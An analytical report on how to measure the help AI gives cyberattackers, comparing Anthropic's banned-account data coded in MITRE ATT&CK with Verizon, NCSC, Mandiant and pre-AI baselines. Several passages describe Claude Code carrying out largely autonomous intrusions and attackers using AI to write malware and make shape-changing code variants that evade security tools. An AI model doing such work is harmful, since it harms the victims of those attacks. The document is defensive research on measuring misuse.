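# Measuring how much AI helps cyberattackers from the techniques seen in real attacks

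## What are attack techniques, and what would AI uplift mean?

When security teams investigate a break-in, they record what the intruder did as a list of techniques from a shared catalogue, such as sending a deceptive email or logging in with an employee's password, so that teams can compare cases. Researchers now also use these lists to estimate how much artificial intelligence helps attackers, and the first results are hard to reconcile. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), published in May, showed that attackers mostly ask AI for help with well-known techniques. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Agencies in the United States,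 Switzerland, Italy and Germany have since issued similar warnings about old kinds of attack at higher speed, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world* (Otto, 2026).

These findings alone do not show how much AI helps attackers. They describe attacks in which AI took part, and AI's contribution depends on how those attacks would have gone without it. AI may add little, since the attackers were using methods they could have learned elsewhere, or it may add a great deal, since the attacks are multiplying.

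### A comparison with something nobody observes

The usual name for that contribution is AI uplift: the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Write Y₁ for the result with AI and Y₀ for the result the same attacker would have had without it, over the same period and against the same targets. Then

uplift = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y might be the number of companies entered or the money stolen. For an attacker who used AI, investigators can hope to learn Y₁. They can never observe Y₀, because it belongs to a month that did not happen. Suppose a gang with AI breaks into twelve companies. If it would have broken into eleven anyway, the uplift is one company, and if it would have managed two, the uplift is ten. The traces in the twelve networks could be the same in both cases.

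So researchers have to estimate Y₀, usually from comparable attackers who did not use AI, and this estimate is called the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds its baseline from threat-intelligence data, past cases and expert review, for attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. AI companies sometimes use a different baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which refers to "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools" and gives no figure for "material". If those public tools include other AI models, the choice of baseline greatly affects the estimated uplift. An attacker who could switch to a free rival model has gained little from this particular model but may still have gained a lot from AI. For the puzzle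 above, the relevant baseline is no AI at all.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes common standards for experiments on AI's effects, collects contradictory uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, count any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute used the term for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks with AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has applied it to the improvement of one model over an earlier one, which involves no human attacker. "Uplift" also suggests a gain, but the difference defined above can be zero, or negative if an attacker loses time on generated code that does not run.

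Uplift also doesn't have to be a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says uplift "is not well defined" and recommends measuring success at several points along a task instead of treating uplift as a yes-or-no question. The same approach applies to intrusions, where AI might save an attacker a week of programming but not help them gain initial access at all.

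### Use, volume and harm

Evidence that attackers use AI does not by itself show uplift. People who adopt a new tool often differ from those who do not, and *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI use and better results can occur together in an organisation without one causing the other. Likewise, if the more ambitious criminal gangs adopt AI first, gangs that use AI will look more successful even if it does not help them.

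Attack volume is a different quantity again, and so is harm. Murray and colleagues, in work led by the risk-research group SaferAI, keep them apart by splitting the expected yearly harm from one type of attack into four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In a made-up example, 100 attackers each make ten attempts, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $50,000 of damage. That gives twenty successful attacks and $1 million of harm. Harm doubles to $2 million if AI either lets each attacker make twenty attempts or raises the chance of success to 4%. Murray and colleagues call the first effect volume uplift and the second efficacy uplift, and they add target uplift for the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. In their nine models of attacks, no single factor accounted for most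 of the increase. These results are estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts, so they reflect informed expectations, not what attackers have done.

The number of attacks can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more criminals or better reporting. Harm depends on the victim as much as the attacker. An intruder can shut down a hospital with a stolen password and no help from AI. Someone who uses AI to build working malware but never releases it has had real help but caused no harm.

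*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), draws a similar distinction between "capability uplift", which means that more people can launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which means that attacks grow in scale and speed. This distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction in the NCSC's warning, which, as Martin quotes it, says that the attackers' AI tools provide "no new capability" and also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". A tool that searches continuously and cheaply may do nothing a competent intruder could not do by hand, but still let the intruder work through many more targets.

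### Coding an ordinary intrusion

Most of this evidence is described in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observations of real attacks. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and each has an identification number.

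Suppose an employee receives an email that seems to come from the IT department and links to a copy of the firm's login page. The employee types in a password. The intruder logs in with it, looks up which other accounts exist, gathers documents from the machine, packs them into one compressed file and has a script send the file out. An analyst might code the case like this:

| What happened | Tactic | Technique | ID |
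|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email | Initial Access | Phishing | T1566 |
| Login with the stolen password | Initial Access | Valid Accounts | T1078 |
| Search for other accounts | Discovery | Account Discovery | T1087 |
| Gathering of documents | Collection | Data from Local System | T1005 |
| Packing into one file | Collection | Archive Collected Data | T1560 |
| Transfer by script | Exfiltration | Automated Exfiltration | T1020 |

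Some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, Develop Capabilities (T1587) covers making tools before an attack, and it includes the sub-technique Malware Development (T1587.001). In early 2026, the catalogue had fourteen tactics.

Another careful analyst could label this attack differently. MITRE has a separate entry, Phishing for Information (T1598), for messages meant to extract information from the victim, and it could fit this email, which was meant to get a password. The email would then move from Initial Access to Reconnaissance, the stage of gathering information before an attack, which would change any count by tactic. Valid Accounts is listed under several tactics because an attacker can use a real password both to get in and to come back later.

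More important for AI, the list doesn't record how the intruder did each thing. The email is coded T1566 even if a language model wrote it, and the six codes are the same whether a person took three weeks over the steps or a program took twenty minutes. To find uplift in such a list, analysts therefore have to look for changes in which techniques appear or how often, and a gain in speed alone changes neither within a single case.

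### Who holds the records

Two very different groups compile these lists. One is AI companies, which hold provider data, meaning records of how banned accounts used their models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, turned its records into technique data. Anthropic banned accounts that its automated safeguards and human investigators found breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Its team then summarized each account's activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. The team kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to code, which left 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, with 13,873 observations.

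Of the 832 accounts, 54 (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, the tactic of spreading from one machine to others inside a network. But lateral movement makes up only 0.7% of the observations. Both figures are correct, but either could mislead readers about how common the behaviour is if its unit is left out.

Provider data leaves no doubt that attackers used AI, because the company has their requests and the model's answers. But the company usually cannot tell whether malware reached a victim. It cannot see what the attacker did by hand or with another company's model, and its data omits attackers it failed to catch. These gaps are smaller when the model itself carries out the attack, and four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands. They are larger for attackers who use no commercial service. The NCSC attributes much of the recent activity to hacking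 software combined with cheap open models, which attackers can run on their own machines, or with illegally resold access.

Incident data, by contrast, start with the victims. Verizon's report draws on almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, forensics firms, police forces and insurers, and this year's edition covers more than 31,000 incidents from 145 countries. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, meaning someone confirmed that data had been disclosed to an unauthorised party. An attack that only knocks a website offline is normally an incident but not a breach. Such records contain information an AI company lacks about how the attackers got in, what they stole and often how much the attack cost. They have gaps too, because victims are secretive and investigations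 are difficult. Verizon also codes them in its own scheme, VERIS, so anyone comparing them with ATT&CK lists has to translate them first.

Incident investigators seldom know whether AI was involved. Verizon wonders whether an organisation under attack could even see that the attackers were using it. A phishing email with no spelling mistakes, for example, is only weak evidence that AI wrote it. But AI use is sometimes visible. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, identifies both the attack software and one of the language models behind it.

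The two findings in the puzzle come from opposite sides of this divide. Verizon's report consists mostly of incident data, but its result about well-known techniques rests on an earlier version of Anthropic's records, which covered 793 attackers over eleven months. The rise in the NCSC's figures comes from organisations that reported being attacked, and it began in September 2026, six months after Anthropic's records end. Neither source supplies Y₀, because Anthropic's records contain only attackers who used AI, and the incident data mixes attackers who used AI with those who didn't, mostly without labelling which is which.

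Rodriguez and colleagues combine the two. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat-intelligence group, to see where attackers sought help. They then used breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to judge which stages of an attack take the most time and skill, since help should matter more at those stages. This is a sensible way to guess where uplift would be largest, but it doesn't measure uplift.

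### Four meanings of "new"

Much of the argument over AI and cyberattacks turns on whether anything new is happening, and people mean at least four things by that.

A new vulnerability is a flaw in a product that its maker does not yet know about, such as a bug in the software a company uses for remote access. Finding one can take an expert months, so AI that finds them quickly would be valuable to an attacker. But the break-in that follows would be listed in ATT&CK under Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), the same entry that covers attacks on known flaws, so a list of techniques would not show that the flaw was new.

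A technique is new when the method itself has no catalogued precedent. The first intruder to log in with the scrambled copy of a password that a computer stores, without ever learning the password, invented a technique now catalogued as Pass the Hash. Technique lists are badly suited to spotting the next such invention, because coders match behaviour to existing entries. All 13,873 of Anthropic's observations fitted the catalogue, as one would expect from this procedure. But Anthropic's own analysts think that some of what they saw, such as a model deciding in real time where to go next, deserves new entries.

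Attackers can also combine old techniques in new ways. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which had set up Claude Code to carry out reconnaissance, break-ins, movement through networks and data theft as one largely autonomous operation. The group used 30 techniques under 13 tactics, about as many as each of dozens of attackers the company rated medium risk. Guru and colleagues consider the chaining of techniques new, and a kind of uplift that "a technique-frequency table cannot capture".

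The NCSC's statement that attackers exploited nothing new was about weaknesses in the victims' systems, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. Verizon's finding was about how rare the attackers' methods were. A rare technique is one that few known attack tools use, but it is already listed in the catalogue. For example, few known malicious programs plant code in the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads, but the catalogue has listed this technique for years.

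## How rare are the techniques attackers ask AI for help with?

For a couple of years, the team behind Verizon's report doubted that attackers' experiments with AI would measurably affect real incidents. In late 2025 and early 2026, reports of AI-assisted malware multiplied. Incident records couldn't show whether AI was making a difference, so the team went to Anthropic, which could see what attackers typed into its models. The team wanted to know whether attackers used language models to carry out well-documented techniques more efficiently or to attempt techniques rarely seen in practice. If AI were making uncommon techniques easy to use, defenders would have to improve their protections.

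### How a banned account became data

The 793 attackers in Verizon's data come from Anthropic's records of banned accounts for March 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic coded each account using version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. It worked from a summary of each account's activity, so the data exclude anything the summary left out.

The coding includes both attackers who had Claude write code for a technique and attackers who had Claude carry it out. An entry for password theft may therefore mean that Claude ran commands inside a victim's network, or that somebody asked for a script and never used it.

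Guru and colleagues' observations average 16.7 per account, close to their median of 16 distinct techniques. The researchers most likely counted each technique once per account, however often the account returned to it. If so, an attacker who spent a month perfecting one piece of malware adds no more to that technique's total than one who asked about it once.

The set grew from 793 to 832 accounts when Anthropic added a twelfth month of data for its own report in June. That month added a net 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 a month before. The size of the set depends on how many accounts Anthropic caught and how many of those had enough detail to classify, so the smaller increase is not evidence that attackers were losing interest.

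That requirement for detail also affects the results. It probably excluded anyone who asked for one convincing email and left, and favored accounts with long histories, which tend to contain more techniques.

Verizon's median of 15 techniques per attacker describes the busier misusers of Claude, so the median for everyone who misused it is probably lower. A few attackers sought help with 40 or 50 techniques. Verizon interprets these cases as campaigns spread over many sessions, in which the attacker used the model as a co-developer from beginning to end.

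How Anthropic found the accounts may have an even greater effect on how rare techniques appear. Engineers design automated safeguards around behaviour they anticipate, so they probably catch requests for ordinary ransomware more reliably than requests for obscure techniques. That would make rare techniques look rarer than they are. Rare techniques could also look more common than they are, if human investigators spent most of their time on unusual accounts. Without a record of the accounts Anthropic missed, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

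Verizon refers to "unique threat actors", while Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. One person with two accounts would therefore look like two attackers with shorter lists of techniques. Everyone in the set had also chosen Claude, and an attacker who wants help with unusual techniques might prefer a model with weaker safeguards.

### Counting the programs that use a technique

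MITRE catalogues software as well as techniques, and lists the techniques that people have reported each program or tool using. For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted the programs and tools that MITRE lists as using it, on the hypothesis that a technique used by fewer of them is rarer in real attacks.

The score s(t) is the number of listed programs that use technique t. Each observation of a technique gets that technique's score, so a technique that appears in 300 accounts contributes its score 300 times. Verizon plotted all the scores and highlighted the median and the share of observations it calls rare, those with s(t) ≤ 1.

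An invented example shows the effect of counting this way. Suppose attackers ask about technique A four times, technique B twice and technique C once, and MITRE lists 200 programs for A, 40 for B and none for C. The seven scores are 0, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200 and 200, so the median is 200 and one in seven observations (14%) is rare. If each technique counted only once, the scores would be 0, 40 and 200, so the median would be 40 and a third of the techniques would be rare. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things, and Verizon's describes a typical request for help.

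Verizon's plot contains 9,897 observations, and the median score is 55. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK has 842 pieces of software for company systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so 55 would be about one program in fifteen. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations were rare, which is less than one of the plot's forty dots of about 247 observations each.

Among the common techniques, Verizon found basic chores that attackers were probably handing to AI, such as disguising files and cleaning up forensic traces. Guru and colleagues' fuller data suggest the same. Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), which means disguising code so that security software doesn't recognise it, appears in 64.7% of accounts. Data from Local System (T1005) appears in 55.9%, and Impair Defenses (T1562), which covers switching off or tampering with security tools, in 54.9%.

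At the other end, Verizon singles out two cases as more creative. One is VDSO Hijacking, a form of process injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program. The other involves the UEFI firmware that starts a computer.

Verizon's executive summary applies the 2.5% to "AI-assisted malware observations", while the body of the full report applies it to "techniques observed". The number of observations on the plot shows that the executive summary is right, and the difference matters. Guru and colleagues found 482 distinct techniques in their data. If 100 of those were rare and each appeared in two accounts, they would make up 2% of Verizon's observations but a fifth of the techniques attackers asked about. The published figures are therefore compatible with attackers exploring many rare techniques, with only a few people asking about each.

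### The observations that are missing

The rarity plot contains 9,897 observations, roughly a quarter fewer than the 13,200 or so that 793 attackers would produce at the June report's average of 16.7 techniques per account. Verizon gives no reason for the difference.

Malware Development (T1587.001) is the most common technique in Anthropic's data, appearing in 560 of the 832 accounts (67%). The malware entry in MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) lists more than forty groups and campaigns that have built their own malware, but no software that does so. This makes sense, since malware is generally written by people. On Verizon's measure, the technique should therefore score zero and count as rare.

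If Verizon had included writing malware, the rare share would have been at least 5%, not below 2.5%. Assuming that Anthropic kept all the original accounts, at most 39 of the 560 accounts that sought help with writing malware can have been added after Verizon received its data. At least 521 attackers in Verizon's data therefore sought this help, and counting them would add 521 observations with a score of zero to the 9,897.

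Verizon probably scored only the techniques that a program can perform and left out preparation for an attack, such as building tools. It did not drop every technique with a score of zero, because it cites VDSO Hijacking as a prime example of a rare technique, and MITRE's *Process Injection* (2020) entry for VDSO Hijacking lists no programs.

Leaving out malware development would be reasonable, because attackers have written their own malware for decades and a measure that classed this as rare would be useless. But the omission narrows the finding to what the attackers' tools were supposed to do once they ran. The 2.5% does not cover building the tools, which is what most of these attackers came to Claude for.

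### What a count of programs can stand for

Verizon treats a technique found in few programs as "operationally uncommon or difficult to execute", but a technique can be uncommon without being difficult. Firmware implants are rare because they are hard to make, while other techniques may be rare because an attacker who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to use them. If AI users mostly ask about common techniques, the reason may be that AI can't help with the hard ones, or that the common ones work. The rarity score can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for what happens when defences improve and the easy methods begin to fail.

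MITRE warns that the entries in its software list hold only a subset of what each program can do, drawn solely from public reporting. As a result, techniques that intelligence services use quietly will score low, and those that security companies like to write about will score high. The entries also include techniques a program is reported to be able to use, whether or not anyone has seen it use them. Some of the listed software isn't malicious, such as the Windows utility attrib, which displays and changes file attributes.

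The score also counts programs rather than attacks. Agent Smith, a piece of Android malware that infected around 25 million devices, adds one to the score of every technique it uses, and so does a custom tool that one spy agency used against one embassy. Programs from 2007 are still on the list, so a technique that was popular fifteen years ago and has since died out keeps its high score.

How rare a request appears also depends on how finely the coder labels each behaviour. Verizon gives Process Injection (T1055) as its example of a well-known, well-documented technique, and 30.3% of Anthropic's accounts asked about it. VDSO Hijacking, one of the two rare techniques Verizon highlights, is a sub-technique of Process Injection. An analyst who recorded a VDSO Hijacking request as Process Injection would have given it a high score, while one who used the exact sub-technique would have given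 it zero. The same request can therefore land at either end of the plot, depending on how much detail the account's summary kept.

Verizon's cut-off for rare, at most one known program, is also strict. The firmware case, which Verizon picks out as a standout, seems to correspond to an entry called System Firmware, for which MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) lists three programs. If so, the technique isn't rare by Verizon's definition, though it would be with a cut-off of five. Close to half of all the observations involve techniques with between two and 55 known programs, and Verizon's two headline numbers don't show how they are spread across that range. The spread matters because defenders are unlikely to be as familiar with a technique that has four known programs as with one that has fifty.

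The measure is still informative despite these problems. The errors would have to be large and run in the same direction for a median of 55 to be evidence that attackers mostly ask for help with rare techniques. File obfuscation is common by any sensible measure, and almost two-thirds of the accounts asked about it. The 2.5% figure for rare techniques is less reliable, because it depends on the coding, the cut-off and the omitted observations. It is also hard to interpret without the same figure for attackers who do not use AI, since it could be twice the usual share or half of it.

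A repeat of the study could miss AI's effect on attackers, because that effect would also change the list used to score techniques. If AI made firmware implants easy to build, more attackers would use them, security companies would publish reports on them, and MITRE would add the new programs to its list. The technique would then score as common, and an analyst in 2028 would conclude that AI users still relied on familiar methods. To avoid this, analysts would have to score new observations against an edition of the list from before attackers took up AI.

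They would also have to account for changes to the techniques themselves. Defence evasion was the largest tactic in Anthropic's data, present in 84.4% of accounts. In April 2026, MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains. The October edition then added techniques that involve AI directly. The parent entry for building attack tools, MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020), now mentions that attackers may use AI for development and gives an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems as an example. Anthropic's accounts, coded to version 18, predate these changes.

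### Verizon's conclusion and how long it may hold

Verizon concludes that AI's main effect at present is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", and that AI is not yet opening up "novel or rare attack surfaces". Verizon advises that defenders don't need to reinvent their protections today but do need to keep up with faster and more adaptive attackers.

The rarity data support one part of this, that attackers seldom sought help with rare techniques, but they can't show whether any techniques were novel. As Verizon points out, "rare" here does not mean new, because Anthropic coded every technique under an existing ATT&CK heading. A technique missing from ATT&CK could even have been coded under a heading with a high score.

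The plot doesn't establish "automating and scaling" either, because the rarity score doesn't measure speed or the number of victims. The claim is plausible, and Verizon supports it with other evidence, including Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign in which Claude Code did most of the work.

The most doubtful claim is that defenders already know how to detect these techniques. A technique can be well documented and still evade detection. Disguising code (T1027) is among the best documented, and its whole purpose is to get past security software. According to Guru and colleagues, attackers used Claude to produce variants of their code that keep changing form, so that software looking for known patterns would not recognise them. Every such variant falls under T1027 and gets the same high score, whether or not any security product would have caught it. A high score shows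 that defenders know of the technique, but only tests against real security products could show whether they can stop a new variant of it.

Verizon wrote that, given the pace of AI, its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". It suggested watching how many attackers become a higher risk, how many seek help with a wider range of techniques, and which ones begin to do things that are harder for defenders to detect.

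The warning was reasonable, because the data stop in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April. Guru and colleagues describe Mythos as finding and exploiting software flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations. When Verizon's report appeared in May, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) pointed out that it contained no data from Mythos. Verizon had drafted its passage on the use of AI to find flaws in February, and had to revise it before publication. In a footnote, it described the leading experts in the field as on the edges of their seats.

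A model that helps attackers exploit unknown flaws could change what they achieve without changing the rarity score, because ATT&CK has a single entry for break-ins through unknown flaws and through long-known ones.

By the autumn, Anthropic was making much stronger claims than Verizon about how much AI helps attackers. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) states that AI has uplifted "every layer of offensive operations", from reconnaissance to exploitation. Its evidence includes a hacktivist using stolen access keys and a state spy, each of whom kept up a campaign against several victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic selected these cases, and as a company that sells AI models and publishes reports on their misuse, it has reasons to choose striking ones.

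The September claim and the finding about rarity can both be true, because Anthropic is describing how much skill and labour an attack requires, while Verizon counted how many tools already exist for each technique. A lone attacker who runs a large campaign using only techniques that score 55 or more would confirm both.

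## How rare are the techniques of attackers who do not use AI?

Whether Verizon's 2.5% is high or low depends on what comparable attackers do without AI, and different assumptions about them can reverse the answer.

Suppose a catalogue has 100 techniques, which known attackers have used 2,000 times in all. Twenty of the techniques have one recorded use each, and the other eighty account for the remaining 1,980. If new attackers choose techniques in proportion to past use, they will pick a rare one 1% of the time (20 in 2,000). If they are equally likely to choose any technique, they will pick a rare one 20% of the time. An observed rate of 2.5% is two and a half times the first figure and an eighth of the second. An analyst who compares it with the first could report that AI is spreading rare techniques, and one who compares it with the second could report that AI keeps attackers to common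 ones.

Copying is closer to how attackers behave, since they share tools and reuse what works. Random choice is useful mainly as an outer limit.

### The same sum with real counts

Rahman and Williams (2022), in *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, analyzed the technique lists of 115 hacker groups and 484 malicious programs from version 10 of the catalogue. The 599 lists average 13.6 techniques, for a total of about 8,150 recorded uses of 172 different techniques. Forty-one of these techniques (24%) each appear in fewer than 1% of the lists, or at most five lists. Together they account for at most 205 of the recorded uses, or 2.5%.

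The match with Verizon's figure is a coincidence, because Verizon's cut-off for "rare" was one program and the cut-off here is five users. With a cut-off of one user, the 41 techniques could account for at most 41 uses, or 0.5%.

Those counts leave out sub-techniques, which include much of the rare behaviour. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (Rahman, Basak and colleagues, 2024) includes them. It covers 667 published reports of attacks from 2008 to 2022, almost all from before generative AI was widely available, and counts 10,370 mentions of techniques. Of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques then in ATT&CK, 142 were never mentioned. Most of the rest were uncommon too. In the largest group, 508 techniques with a low frequency and no trend, the median technique appeared in 0.3% of reports, or two reports. At most half of that group, 254 techniques, can therefore have had fewer than two mentions,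 and 142 of those had none, so at most about 110 had exactly one. Attackers who chose techniques in proportion to these mentions would pick one of those 110 at most about 1.1% of the time. Picking at random from the full list, with every technique equally likely, would give a technique with one mention or none between 24% and 43% of the time.

A model of pure copying never produces a technique without a recorded use, but real attackers sometimes do. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation is something unseen as roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Here that adds up to another 1.1%, so a new sample of ordinary attackers might show a rare share of between 1% and 2%. By comparison, the attackers in Verizon's data look ordinary, or slightly more inclined than usual to use rare techniques.

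This estimate counts reports, while Verizon counted programs. Adding up the rows of a public table, *mitre attack software techniques*, would give the proportional baseline for programs. The table lists 826 programs against 597 technique identifiers.

Any such comparison must also allow for sample size. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), a small set of hand-annotated reports, many techniques appear only once. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) coded 150 reports by hand and found 269 of the 697 techniques and sub-techniques in the current catalogue. The 667 reports from before 2023 contain 452 of the 594 in the catalogue used for them. Fewer techniques look rare as analysts read more reports. Anthropic's 482 distinct techniques from almost 14,000 observations show much the same breadth as the 452 from 10,370 mentions in the pre-2023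 reports.

### Anthropic's figures beside older ones

Other numbers from Anthropic's records also change their meaning once a figure from attackers without AI stands next to them.

| | Accounts Anthropic banned, 2025–26 | Groups and programs in ATT&CK (Rahman and Williams) | Attack reports, 2008–22 (Rahman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of techniques | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Any defence evasion | 84.4% | 85% | – |
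| Disguised files or code (T1027) | 64.7% | 51% | 44.8% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% | – | 20.7% |
| Any lateral movement | 6.5% | 16% | – |

Rahman and Williams found the same 84.4% share for defence evasion among groups and programs catalogued before ChatGPT existed, so the figure is not evidence that AI is especially useful for hiding. The number of techniques per attacker is also unremarkable, especially since Rahman and Williams left out sub-techniques, which lowers their median.

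The bottom two rows do differ, in opposite directions. Accounts that used AI were far more likely to seek help with collecting files from a machine and less than half as likely to seek help with spreading through a network. This is probably because the accounts show what attackers asked a model to do, while the older lists show what attackers and their programs did. A program that gathers files is the kind of thing people ask a coding assistant to write. Spreading through a network often means logging in to one machine after another with ordinary administrator tools, which an attacker can do by hand. Rahman and colleagues also found that Data from Local System was one of the few techniques already on the rise between 2018 and 2022, so some of the gap in file collection may have nothing to do with AI.

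### Where a baseline could come from

The best-known candidate is *Macro-ATT&CK 2024*, a set of technique frequencies compiled by Splunk, a security software company that Cisco owns. It contains more than 2,400 observations from 2020 to 2024. Each observation is the published percentage of incidents in which one organisation saw a particular technique in a given year. Splunk merged figures from several organisations, which reduces the effect of any one organisation's quirks.

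Fetterman's *Autonomous Adversaries* compares the five-year frequencies with tests in which researchers asked three 2024 models for help with individual techniques. The models were good at Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), the eighth most common technique, which involves copying tools into a victim's network. They were inconsistent at clearing event logs, which ranked fifteenth. The models are long out of date, but the same comparison can still be used to find common techniques that AI could speed up. It does not show whether attackers who use AI choose different techniques from those who don't.

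For that purpose the dataset has serious faults. Two of its five years come after the release of ChatGPT, so some of the attackers in it used AI. It gives percentages without the lists behind them, so nobody can work out how many techniques each attacker used or which ones were used together. It also handles rare techniques badly. Anand's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* extended the analysis to 2025 with data from Cisco's incident responders, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and the security companies Red Canary and Mandiant, and averaged each technique's frequency over only the sources that listed it. If one source in four lists a technique, at 8%, this method gives an average of 8%, while counting the other three as zeros gives 2%.

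Some of Anand's figures also seem to rest on very few cases. Six of them are 31.3%, for techniques as different as phishing and the use of proxy servers, and others are 18.8%, 25% and 37.5%. These are all multiples of one sixteenth, rounded, which suggests that they came from a single source with sixteen cases. The lowest frequency above zero in such a source is 6.3%, so sixteen cases are too few to distinguish a technique that 2% of attackers use from one that nobody uses.

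Yearly reports from a single incident-response firm avoid the problem of mixing sources. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, but its cases may still include attackers who used AI. It reports that attackers increasingly used AI for reconnaissance, deceptive messages and writing malware, and investigators often can't see these early stages.

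The mix of attackers also changes from year to year. Among the groups Mandiant tracked, those after money fell from 55% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, and spies rose from 8% to 16%. Suppose that rare techniques make up 5% of what spies use and 1% of what everyone else uses, and that each tracked group contributes equally. The overall rare share would then rise from 1.3% to 1.6%, an increase of about a quarter, even if no attacker changed techniques.

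Attacks from before 2023 are useful because hardly any of the attackers could have used a capable language model. The 667 reports that Rahman and colleagues assembled are the most carefully prepared set of this kind. Several companies often write up the same attack, and counting a famous attack several times would make its techniques look more common than they were. The researchers therefore merged reports that named the same group or program and appeared within two months of each other. They chose two months after checking samples of twenty pairs of reports. The two reports described the same incident in 95% of pairs published up to one month apart, 85% of pairs one to two months apart, and 15% of pairs two to three months apart.

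The main weakness of an old baseline is that much besides AI has changed since. Companies have moved their data to cloud services, MITRE has revised its catalogue, and criminals have found new ways to make money. Comparing 2026 with 2019 would attribute the effects of all these changes to AI. This would be less of a problem if techniques hardly changed before AI arrived. Rahman and colleagues tested for trends between 2018 and 2022 and found 27 techniques rising, 5 falling and the rest flat. The flat results are weak evidence of stability, because with only five yearly figures the test detects a trend only when a technique's share moves the same way practically every year.

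The ideal comparison would be with attackers of the same skill, with the same aims and targets in the same months, who differ only in not using AI. Finding them requires reliable labels for who used AI, and investigators seldom have those. If half of the supposedly AI-free group uses AI unnoticed, a true difference of two percentage points shrinks to one. In general, if a share p of the comparison group secretly uses AI, then

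measured difference = (1 − p) × true difference

As AI use becomes universal, p approaches 1 and the measured difference approaches zero, however much AI helps. The few attackers still working without it will also be atypical, perhaps because they are unusually secretive or have stopped learning new tools.

Attackers who don't use AI may still benefit from it, because they buy programs and access from others. Mandiant found that when one gang breaks in and another takes over, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A single attack may therefore combine the work of a gang that uses AI with that of one that doesn't, so it couldn't be classified simply as done with or without AI.

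### What reaches the records

Every baseline drawn from real incidents leaves out some attacks. According to an appendix to Verizon's report, an attack is counted only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, its record met quality rules, and an organisation willing to share data had that record. Verizon therefore warns against reading "48% of breaches involved ransomware" as a 48% chance of being hit. Some rare techniques are also designed to escape notice. A malicious program hidden in a computer's firmware may never appear in any statistics, but an AI company sees a request for such a program whether or not a victim ever finds it. Incident data therefore makes attackers look more conventional than they are, and AI users look more adventurous by comparison.

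The techniques a source reports depend on how it observes attacks. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* covers 110,000 confirmed threats at 1,700 organisations. The company tries to stop intruders early, so its data contain more from the first stages of an attack, whereas firms called in after a breach see more of the middle and the end. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023 and found that incident responders and managed security services reported two to three times as many distinct techniques as sources that relied on automated monitoring or public information.

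Preparation is the hardest stage of an attack to observe. In the edition of ATT&CK that Rahman and colleagues used, reconnaissance and building or buying tools account for 299 of 10,514 recorded examples, or 2.8%. Two-thirds of Anthropic's banned accounts sought help with writing malware, which is preparation. Comparing these accounts with incident data would make AI users seem to prepare far more than other attackers, but only because Anthropic could observe their preparation.

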